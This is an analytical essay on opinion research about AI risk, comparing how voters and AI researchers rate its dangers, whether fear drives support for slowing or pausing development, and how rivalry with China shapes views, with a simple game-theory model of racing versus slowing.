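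### How voters and experts rated 18 risks

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 396 voters and 118 experts to rate each of 18 possible harms from advanced AI on two sliders. Respondents used the first to estimate the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the harm would happen "in the next decade or two", and the second to rate its impact on society, from negligible to catastrophic.

Voters rated the harms as more likely than experts did, and as more damaging if they happened. The gap was about twice as large for damage as for likelihood (0.65 versus 0.31 on the scale of the paper's statistical models).

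Voters and experts ranked the risks similarly. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were less likely than economic or ethical harms but much more damaging. Voters were more worried than experts about misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons, even after accounting for voters' higher ratings in general. Voters also thought existential risks were more likely than experts did.

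Voters who rated misuse as likely also tended to rate geopolitical conflict as likely, while experts' ratings of such harms were more independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that voters commonly link these risks. Some voters may instead have had a general feeling about AI and rated every risk to match it. If so, the gap between voters and experts may reflect a difference in their general feeling about AI more than 18 separate disagreements.

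After the ratings, participants chose one of four responses to the risks: accelerate AI progress, maintain the current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Voters were significantly more likely to choose slowing or pausing, and experts were more likely to choose maintaining or accelerating. The paper charts the share for each answer but doesn't give the numbers, though the anonymised data are online. Its test statistic for the difference between the groups was 56 for pace and 18 for who should manage the risks. Because the same people answered both questions, the higher figure for pace means the two groups disagreed more about speed than about governance.

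The expert sample is the weak point of this comparison. Of the researchers invited, 1.5% completed the survey, and they may have been unusually concerned or unconcerned about AI. But that figure isn't an ordinary response rate, because the invitation offered $50 for ten minutes' work and warned that the survey would close once a fixed number of people had taken part. The sample may therefore consist partly of those who saw the invitation first.

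The experts also differed from the voters in ways that have little to do with expertise. The experts were 32 years old on average and 84% were men, while the voters averaged 44 and about half were men. The experts came from around the world, and the voters were all American. The paper reports no adjustment for these differences. Women were more likely than men to want careful development in Fox News' December 2025 poll, so part of the gap between experts and voters may exist because the experts were mostly young men.

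### Researchers are evenly split on pace

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked many more researchers about pace. Since 2016, it has surveyed people who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading AI journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as the largest and longest-running of its kind. AI Impacts asks respondents which global rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic.

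According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers took part in October 2023. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports. AI Impacts ran the next wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, gives the new results:

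| Preferred pace over the next five years | Researchers, December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Faster | 34% |
| Current | 29% |
| Slower | 34% |

The share who preferred "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%, still a small minority. The samples were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the rise, even if only a quarter of the respondents saw the question.

The results are also older than their publication date. A researcher who was happy with the current pace in December 2024 was judging AI progress before the events of 2026. The same person might now call the current pace too fast, even if their ideal pace hasn't changed.

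The researchers' split on pace is more surprising given their estimates of risk. On a general question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only 34% wanted slower progress, so at least 17% of researchers must have put the risk at 10% or more without preferring a slower pace.

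Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Grace replies that it's important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. Van Erven's objection applies less to the question on pace, which doesn't require respondents to imagine a particular disaster.

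Wording can greatly affect even specialists' answers. In the December 2024 wave, researchers put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. The even split on pace could likewise depend on the word "optimistic", since a researcher might feel hopeful about fast progress and still prefer a slower and safer course.

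A small survey suggests that more researchers may now favour slowing AI development. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Almost 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The margin of error is at least 9 points, so this figure alone doesn't differ clearly from the 34% of 2024. But Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes what is probably the same survey and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. If it is the same survey, at least a tenth wanted to stop.

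If so, the researchers have moved closer to the public, but a larger survey would have to confirm this. Cybernews asked a different question than AI Impacts and recruited its respondents differently, and people who had followed the summer's alarming news may have been more likely to respond.

### Trust in international bodies and the military

AI researchers were sympathetic to international governance before the current debate began. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in September and October 2019, about 17% of those they invited. They asked how much respondents would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

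Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations were the most trusted, both averaging above 2 on a scale where 2 meant "a fair amount of trust". The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Trust in most Western technology companies was moderate, while Facebook and the Chinese companies were trusted less. National militaries were among the least trusted.

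Zhang and colleagues compared these answers with the 2018 survey of the American public by Zhang and Dafoe:

| Average on a scale from 0 to 3 | Researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Trust in the US military | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Importance of managing risks from US-China competition over AI | 1.77 | 2.52 |

*The researchers' figure for the US military covers only those working in the United States.*

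The researchers and the public ranked the UN and the military in opposite order on trust. The surveys worded the trust questions slightly differently, but that probably can't explain the reversal. The researchers were an international group, so nationality may account for part of the difference in trust in the UN. It can't account for much of the difference in trust in the military, because the researchers who were asked about the military all worked in the United States, although some had presumably grown up elsewhere.

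Voters and experts may have chosen the same answer in October 2023 for different reasons. Researchers had a fairly high opinion of intergovernmental bodies, so many of the experts may have wanted one in charge. Americans had little trust in the UN, so more of the voters may have had treaties or NGOs in mind.

The low rating for US-China competition is harder to interpret. Researchers were asked how important it was for "tech companies and governments" to manage the issue carefully, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may have considered the risks real but doubted that such management would help. Researchers who had studied in China rated it 2.26, compared with 1.59 for those who had studied in Europe. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 AI risk experts, in a later assessment for the MIT AI Risk Initiative, placed the AI race among the five greatest threats.

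All of Zhang and colleagues' data predate ChatGPT, and recent evidence on researchers' views of international institutions is thin. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier companies in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They often worried that it would concentrate power or speed up progress out of public view, but they disagreed about how to govern it, and some explained why particular remedies might be worse than the problem. Researchers can therefore trust international bodies in general without agreeing on what such a body should do.

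### The employees who asked for a slowdown

In July 2026, hundreds of AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for a slowdown, according to Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*. The letter shows that many people in the industry wanted slower development and were willing to say so publicly. It can't show what share of AI workers agreed, because it didn't record opposition.

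Some employees who didn't sign will have agreed but worried about their careers, some will have objected to a particular passage, and others will have wanted AI to advance faster. Even if we knew how many people the companies employed, the share who signed would be only a minimum estimate of support.

The letter is still useful for comparing explanations, because the signatories asked for something that could hurt their employers and perhaps their own income. Unlike the letter, the AI Impacts survey let respondents choose any pace, but according to Portfolio, it probably reached too few people at the leading companies, because it finds its sample through conferences and journals where those companies have been publishing less.

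### Why would experts be less keen to slow down?

The public generally expects slower AI progress than experts do, so overestimating the technology doesn't seem to be why it wants AI slowed, though a common explanation for the disagreement is that experts know more. In forecasts collected by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a project that tracks predictions about AI, the public expected less progress than experts on 71% of the questions. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

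Experts also predicted AI progress more accurately than the public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and the general public had underestimated it even more. So Americans want AI to slow down even though they have tended to underestimate its speed.

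Experts might instead know that particular harms are hard to bring about. That would be a good reason to trust them on whether AI systems will malfunction, but a weaker reason to trust them on misuse, one of the areas where voters and experts differed most. A machine-learning researcher doesn't necessarily know much about terrorist groups or biological weapons. Working closer to the most advanced systems also doesn't seem to make people expect less from them. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical that automated AI research would cause explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were.

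Expected benefits explain the gap better. In Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison, as reported by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. People who expect AI to cure diseases think a delay would lose more than people who expect little from it do, so two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about how fast AI should develop.

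Many researchers who are optimistic about AI also take its dangers seriously. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, according to AI Impacts. Some insiders also believe slowing down would improve safety less than outsiders assume, because they can learn to make dangerous AI safe only by building it. Down To Earth lists this belief among the companies' main reasons for carrying on.

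But experts' optimism may partly result from financial interest. AI researchers benefit in salary, grants and reputation when the field grows quickly. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter, describes a 2026 study in which AI experts expected a bigger boost to economic growth than economists, professional-level forecasters or the public did. The newsletter attributes this partly to experts talking up their own business. It could also be that people who already expect great things from AI are more likely to choose a career in it.

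Direct stakes in the leading companies can't explain the whole gap. AI Impacts probably surveyed too few of those companies' employees to account for it, yet only about a third of its respondents wanted slower progress. The July letter also shows that people with a financial interest in AI can still ask for a slowdown. Milder interests, such as an academic's hope for research funding, could still contribute to the gap.

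Finally, the researchers who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, though nobody is sure in which direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many optimists about the field. Others suspect that they include too many worried researchers. Commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered what would follow if people concerned about risk were three times as likely to respond.

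The same calculation works for pace. About 10% of the researchers invited in December 2024 replied, and 34% of those in the analysis wanted slower progress. If supporters of slower progress had been three times as likely as everyone else to respond, their true share would be the first figure below. If supporters of faster progress had been three times as likely to respond, it would be the second:

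$$\frac{34/3}{34/3+66} \approx 15\%, \qquad \frac{34}{34/3+66} \approx 44\%$$

The true share could therefore be far from 34%, but even with this much distortion in either direction, supporters of slower progress would still be a minority.

If AI researchers as a whole share the public's views on how fast AI should develop, the survey of them must have had extreme self-selection. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, Americans who wanted to slow AI down outnumbered those who wanted to speed it up by nine to one. The researchers surveyed were evenly split, so those who wanted faster progress would have had to be nine times as likely to respond as those who wanted slower progress. The poll of Americans, unlike the researcher survey, didn't offer the current pace as an answer. But even if every researcher who chose the current pace would rather slow down than speed up, supporters of faster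 progress would still have had to be about five times as likely to respond.

The AI Impacts results make it unlikely that self-selection alone created the gap, and the forecasts count against the idea that the public just overestimates AI. Optimism and financial interest are much harder to separate, because the people who expect the most from AI are often those who earn money from it. A survey could try to separate them by asking researchers about their employer and any shares they hold, then comparing the pace preferred by those who expect similar benefits but have different financial stakes.

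## Does fear of AI explain support for slowing it?

Americans who see more danger in AI are much more likely to want it slowed down, but that doesn't prove fear is the reason. Few experiments have tested whether making people see more danger changes the policies they want. Many people who aren't concerned about humanity's survival would also accept slower development.

The idea that fear explains support for slowing could mean three things:

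- **Groups:** Countries or parties where more people see danger also have more people who want AI slowed.
- **Individuals:** People who see more danger are more likely than others to want AI slowed.
- **Cause:** Someone who came to see more danger would become more likely to want AI slowed.

The first two can be true without the third. For example, people who dislike new technology in general would tend to call AI dangerous and also want it slowed. The two opinions would then go together even if a frightening news story changed nobody's mind about how fast AI should develop.

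### People who see more risk want more restrictions

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on individuals. It draws on a survey of 1,099 US adults conducted between May and July 2023, and uses "digital minds" to mean generative AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT. Respondents came from several online panels, and the sample closely matched the census on age, gender, education, race, income and region.

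Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and Bullock and colleagues averaged the ratings into three scores:

| Score | Statements | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Support for slowing | Supports public campaigns to slow AI development; supports government regulation that slows it; opposes such regulation (reversed) | 4.79 |
| Support for bans | Supports banning the development of general AI smarter than humans; a global ban on data centers large enough to train such AI; a global ban on developing sentience in robots or AIs | 4.71 |
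| Perceived risk | AI is likely to cause human extinction; robots or AIs may harm me personally; people in the USA; future generations | 4.56 |

The correlation between perceived risk and support was 0.60 for slowing and 0.64 for bans. Bullock and colleagues then used a regression to compare people who were alike in age, gender, income, education, race, politics, exposure to AI and three kinds of trust. Among such people, a difference of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with a difference of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing. One standard deviation was 1.62 points for perceived risk and 1.56 points for support for slowing, so on the seven-point scale this is

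$$0.49 \times 1.56 \approx 0.76 \text{ points}$$

We would expect someone who scores 6 on perceived risk to score about 1.4 points higher on support for slowing AI, and 1.8 points higher on support for bans, than an otherwise similar person who scores 3.

The same calculation for trust gives much smaller differences. An asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

| One standard deviation more of... | Support for slowing | Support for bans |
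|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.76 points | +0.96 points |
| Trust in government | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.22 | +0.08* |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.28 | −0.26 |

Demographic traits, politics and exposure to AI together explained only 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI. Adding trust raised this to 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. Perceived risk therefore predicts someone's opinion on slowing AI better than their age or politics does, but more than half of the variation remains unexplained.

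Perceived risk may look more strongly linked to support for bans than to support for slowing AI partly because of how the survey phrased its statements. Someone who agreed with every statement would score 7 on both perceived risk and bans, but only 5 on slowing, because one of the slowing statements is reverse-scored. The tendency to agree regardless of content was probably modest. Average agreement was 4.90 with the statement supporting regulation that slows AI and 3.40 with the one opposing it. The average of these two figures is 4.15, compared with 4 if respondents had been perfectly consistent.

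Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government more are keener on slowing AI, but this result appears only when comparing people with equal trust in AI companies and in AI itself. People who trust governments tend to trust those too. Without the statistical controls, the government score had almost no correlation with support for slowing (−0.05). On the one question that directly measured trust in governments, the more trusting people were less keen on slowing (−0.28). Two of the three questions in the score asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so it may partly measure whether people think a slowdown is possible.

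Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't test cause and effect. People might want AI slowed because they see it as dangerous, or call it dangerous because they already dislike where it is heading. The survey also focused on AI's risks, which may have influenced some respondents' answers.

### More worry, but not more support for international rules

The seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg also links individuals' fears to the policies they prefer. Before the experiment, respondents rated AI from 1 (always an opportunity for human society) to 7 (always a risk). Those who saw AI more as a risk (5 to 7) and those who saw it more as an opportunity (1 to 3) both preferred safety rules to innovation rules, but the preference was substantially stronger in the first group.

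Lundgren and Tallberg found the same pattern among people who considered AI's consequences unpredictable. People who expected AI to affect them badly also preferred safety more strongly than those who expected to benefit. Respondents answered that question separately for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and the pattern held in each. The researchers had registered all three predictions in advance.

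Perceived risk made much less difference to whether people chose national or international rules. That choice depended more on their attitude to national sovereignty. Fear may therefore increase demand for caution without increasing demand for international rules. This makes sense if people mainly want someone to make AI safe. For example, a worker who fears that an algorithm will fire her unfairly may want strict rules, but a national law could protect her.

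Advocates of a treaty on advanced AI might conclude that, besides warning about danger, they need to explain why one country can't deal with it alone. However, the experiment didn't include questions about superintelligence, and fear of that might be more closely linked to support for international rules.

In RAND's survey, Americans who cared more about monitoring advanced AI leaned towards a multinational partnership. This doesn't show that they were afraid of AI, since someone who is optimistic about it may still think its most powerful versions need careful monitoring.

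The experiment also didn't ask about speed. Safety rules might slow AI development, but respondents could prefer them while hoping companies would find ways to comply without slowing down. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly assigned the proposals but not people's fears, so their comparison has the same problem with cause and effect as the digital minds study.

### Do more worried countries want a pause?

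The September 2026 Politico poll asked people in six Western countries about the danger of AI and about a pause. Between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to irtafax (2026), a Ukrainian-language news site. On average, 12% thought AI was almost certain to do so. Between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none.

The Blaze gives the American answers in more detail:

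| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | All US adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| At least moderate | 63% | 61% | 72% |

Harris voters were 11 points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk from AI, and 14 points more likely to want a pause. This supports the claim that groups that fear AI more are also more likely to support slowing it. But the two groups also listen to different politicians, so some voters may have adopted their side's position on a pause without becoming any more or less afraid.

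Across countries, the evidence is weaker. Nearly two-thirds of people in the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Canada saw at least a moderate risk from AI, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. The shares were apparently lower in Germany and Spain. Support for a pause was highest in the UK, one of the more worried countries, and lowest in Germany, one of the less worried ones.

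That is the pattern we would expect if fear led countries to support a pause, but it could easily be a coincidence. If the six countries' support for a pause had nothing to do with their fear, the highest would still be one of the four more worried countries, and the lowest one of the other two, about a quarter of the time:

$$\frac{4}{6} \times \frac{2}{5} \approx 27\%$$

Support for a pause also varies by only 6 points between the countries, and perceived danger by about 10, so there is little variation to explain.

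Other surveys give partial support. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found more negative views of AI in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia than in five Western European countries, including Germany. In another survey, reported by Social Europe, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. This pattern fits the difference between Britain and Germany in support for a pause.

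France fits less well, because the French were about as likely as Britons to see a risk to humanity, though France is in YouGov's less negative group. People can apparently worry about catastrophe while being fairly positive about AI in daily life. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Germans preferred safety to innovation almost as strongly as Britons did, so their weaker support for a pause doesn't mean they are careless about AI.

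Fear of AI and support for a pause also only partly overlap within the United States. Since 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk and 48% chose a pause, at least 15% saw such a risk but didn't choose one. Some didn't know what to choose, and others may have thought a pause would fail or do more harm than good. Only 37% considered the risk significant or almost certain, so at least 11% wanted a pause without seeing that much danger.

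### Extinction is only one of the fears

Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a September 2026 poll, CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to do harm. In a Quinnipiac University poll published the same month, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing it.

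Many Americans who aren't concerned about survival would also accept slower development. In the same Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, 13 points more than the share concerned about survival. So at least 13% of adults supported the standards without saying they had that concern.

The public may care as much about jobs as about human control of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, reported by the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most Democrats and Republicans agreed on both. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, seven in ten Americans said AI would cut jobs, and Generation Z was the most pessimistic.

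Many people also worry about AI companies' power. When CBS News (2026) asked Americans in May why AI companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities said the companies want to gain more power and replace human workers. Fewer said they want to advance science or make everyday tasks easier.

There is less evidence on misinformation. In YouGov's nine-country survey, people expected AI to have some of its worst effects on the news media, jobs and older people. But when they answered about the news media, they could have been thinking of fake news or of journalists losing their jobs to AI.

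These worries call for different remedies. Slowing AI gives workers more time to adjust, but someone worried about unemployment might prefer retraining or higher benefits. People who worry about misinformation may want labels on AI-generated videos and have no opinion on how quickly companies build better models. Someone who fears powerful companies might even oppose a slowdown if it protected the current market leaders from competition. By contrast, a person who thinks the next generation of AI could kill everyone has an obvious reason to delay it.

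We might therefore expect fear of extinction to be the most closely linked to support for slowing. We can't test this with the digital minds study, because only one of its four statements about risk mentioned extinction. The other three were about harm in general, which could mean losing a job or being deceived. People who rated one statement highly also tended to rate the others highly, so even the full data might not separate these fears well.

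Fear of extinction also doesn't seem to make AI a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% considered human extinction from AI likely and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% considered extinction likely but didn't name AI, only about 2% did both. So about 7% of those who considered extinction likely named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else, a difference too small to mean much given the rounding.

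"Don't care" may be too harsh. A voter who thinks AI could end humanity within 50 years may still rank this year's rent first, or doubt that any candidate would do anything about AI. The poll also took place before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Some campaigners have concluded that everyday harms are the better argument. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for warning people about threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health rather than about catastrophe. The consultancy Engagious reached a similar conclusion from focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Its *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then turning to the Hugging Face break-in. It places the dangers of human misuse before the threat from AI acting by itself.

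Focus groups help identify which messages people understand and like, but they are too small to show how many voters a message would persuade. Engagious also didn't randomly assign people to different messages.

### What happens when people hear about the risks?

An experiment can test whether fear of AI causes support for slowing it by randomly choosing who hears about AI's dangers. If those who hear the message then support slowing AI more than those who don't, the message caused the difference. To support the claim, the message has to both make people see more risk and change the policies they support, but most of the available studies test only whether people see more risk.

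The largest study, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased algorithms. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of how people come to treat AI as human. Participants remained much more concerned about the immediate risks.

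Headlines can therefore change how dangerous AI seems, at least briefly, but arguments may not change it by much. In a study of about 570 people by AI Impacts, arguments about AI risk increased the perceived likelihood of an existential catastrophe by an average of 1.3%, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. When participants also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. The estimates also depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons, which suggests that many didn't have a firm number in mind.

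A public event at Harvard University seems to have had a larger effect on people who were already worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 attendees. Their average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and they became more likely to agree that it should be a global priority. But the study had no comparison group, and people who attend such an event aren't typical. Some may also have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted.

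None of these findings shows a change in support for slowing AI, but an experiment with 1,200 Americans provides more direct evidence. Some participants read a fearful, hopeful or mixed message about existential risk from AI. The fearful message raised perceived risk the most and had the clearest positive effect on support for a six-month pause. This is the best evidence that fear of AI increases support for slowing it, although it comes from one study that measured opinions soon after people read the message.

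The same experiment suggests that support for regulating AI depends on more than fear. All three messages increased support, but the hopeful one increased it the most, even though it raised perceived risk less than the fearful one. The hopeful message also made people more confident that regulation would work. People who fear AI may not support regulation if they doubt it would work. This could also help explain the digital minds result for trust in government, since that score partly measured whether people believed governments could regulate AI.

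Warnings about jobs may have a similar effect on some people. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko, which found that presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. But regulation could mean many things besides slowing AI development.

When a message increases support for a pause, perceived risk may not be the reason. A frightening text might also make people angry at AI companies or make them think experts want a pause, and either could change their opinion. To separate these explanations, researchers could give everyone the same description of a pause and vary only the estimate of the danger.

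The digital minds study gives a rough idea of how much a message might achieve. Suppose that the whole association between perceived risk and support for slowing were causal, which is generous. A message that raised someone's perceived risk by half a point on the seven-point scale would then raise their support for slowing by

$$0.5 \times \frac{0.76}{1.62} \approx 0.23 \text{ points}$$

That would change the minds of some people near the middle of the scale but very few committed opponents. An effect this small would also fit the lack of any clear change in opinion after the break-in at Hugging Face.

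## Does support for slowing depend on China and other countries doing the same?

For some people it does. In a May 2024 poll, the share of American voters who wanted limits on AI development fell from 66% to 50% after they answered questions about China. Many of those who still wanted limits had just said they had no trust in China to keep an agreement. Most other polls don't mention another country, or mention one without making respondents face a hard choice.

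### A two-country example

Suppose two countries are developing advanced AI, and each can either slow down or race. The table shows how good each outcome is for your country. The numbers are hypothetical, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| | The other country slows | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Your country slows | 4 | 0 |
| Your country races | 3 | 2 |

Your country likes a joint slowdown best. If it knew that the other side would slow down, it should do the same, because 4 beats 3. If it knew that the other side would race, it should race too, because 2 beats 0. When it isn't sure, the decision depends on the probability $p$ that the other side complies. Slowing pays if

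$$4p + 0(1-p) > 3p + 2(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The threshold is above one half because slowing loses 2 points if the other side races but gains only 1 if it complies. A country that put the chance of compliance at 60% would therefore race, even though it would prefer a joint slowdown to any other outcome. If both countries reasoned this way, each would get 2 points instead of the 4 it would get from a joint slowdown. A citizen can likewise want AI slowed but oppose her own country slowing first.

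Now suppose that a race between the two is more dangerous than it first seemed, so that its value falls from 2 to 1. Slowing then pays if

$$4p > 3p + (1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Greater danger has made slowing worthwhile at a lower level of trust. But a country that slows down alone isn't safe from its rival's AI. If that danger lowers the value of slowing alone from 0 to −1, the condition becomes

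$$4p - (1-p) > 3p + (1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The threshold returns to its original level, because a rival's racing now harms your country whether or not your country races too. Fear of AI could therefore make people more supportive of a joint slowdown without making them more supportive of slowing alone.

This last version still assumes that a country racing alone is safe from its own AI. If it isn't, and racing alone is worth 2 instead of 3, the threshold drops back to one half. So we need to know both whether people consider AI dangerous and whether they think one country's restraint would reduce the danger.

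Trust can also be irrelevant. If racing alone were worth 5 in the first table, your country would do better by racing whatever the other did. If a race between the two were worse for your country than slowing alone, it would do better by slowing down, even if it were certain that the other would race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out a fuller version for superintelligence, in a preprint that has not gone through peer review. Each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on four things: how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains, how bad a loss of control would be, and how sure anyone can be that superintelligence is possible. Depending on these, the model produces four situations:

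- Both states pause out of self-interest, because a catastrophe would cost far more than winning is worth.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- Both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races, because it sees a chance to overtake.

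The first table above is an example of the third situation. Roussel and colleagues think a stable pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous, and cite American polls as part of their evidence. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The polls are also weak evidence for the conclusion, because a joint pause requires both the American and Chinese governments to see the danger, and little can be learned about the Chinese government's view from polls of Americans.

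### Caution or falling behind?

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that China would keep developing AI anyway. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI for fear that China would gain an advantage. After the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel and colleagues). The think tank noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion in investment.

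Polls that mention this rivalry find more support for caution than the argument would suggest, though some make caution too easy to choose. In December, for example, Fox News (2025) asked voters what the top priority of US policy on AI development should be. Eighty percent chose careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States, while 19% chose rapid advancement "to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations".

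The careful option didn't mention losing the lead, and the rapid option didn't mention danger. A voter who believed that America could be careful and stay ahead would therefore have picked the careful option. The result shows that naming China isn't enough to make most voters want speed, but it doesn't show that they would accept losing the lead.

The September 2026 Politico poll asked respondents to choose between letting their country fall behind for the sake of safety and keeping up even if it meant taking risks. Digi24 reports that 53% in both Canada and the United Kingdom would rather fall behind, even if that gave other countries a technological advantage. Almost half of Americans who had voted for Trump in 2024 said that the United States must not fall behind.

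Of the questions in these polls, this one comes closest to measuring support for slowing down alone, because a country falls behind only if others keep going. In the UK, the 53% is about the same as the 51% who chose a pause in the same poll, so the prospect of falling behind doesn't seem to have deterred many Britons.

But Britons and Canadians have less to lose than Americans if their country slows down alone. Neither country leads in advanced AI, and the country that pulls further ahead might be the United States, an ally. If the United States fell behind, it would probably be behind China. The poll's British and Canadian results are therefore a poor guide to what Americans would accept.

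Trump voters' answers suggest that some support for a pause is conditional. In that poll, 40% of them wanted AI development to continue, while almost half were unwilling to let America fall behind. So at least several percent held that view but had not chosen to continue development. Some of them were presumably undecided about a pause, and others may have wanted one as long as America kept its position.

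In a CBS News poll the same month, most Americans said the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, but most also wanted development to slow down. Since both were majority opinions, some people must have held both.

Wanting the United States to develop AI faster than China and also to slow down can be consistent. If both countries slowed by the same amount, the United States could keep whatever lead it has. But if only the United States slowed, people who want both would have to give up one, and CBS News did not ask which they would give up.

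### How much do Americans care about leading?

People who think their country has to win the AI race have the most to lose if it slows alone. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in late June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important.

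RAND's figure from spring 2025 looks much higher, at 72%, but it includes everyone who rated American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. RAND overstated this result when it called it "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public saw AI as a "must-win domain of strategic competition". Someone who answers 6 is only just past the middle of the scale, and would probably have told Pew that leading was somewhat important. Pew's top three answers add up to 77%, close to RAND's 72%. People who see AI as a must-win contest are more likely to be among the 37% who, according to Sargent and colleagues, gave American leadership the full 10. In both surveys, then, about four in ten feel strongly about leading and about three-quarters care at least a little.

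In RAND's survey, just as many people were concerned about China leading in AI as wanted America to lead, but the correlation between the two answers was only 0.56. So quite a few people care much more about one than the other. Someone who fears China leading but doesn't need America to lead might be content if nobody led, and a joint slowdown would suit them.

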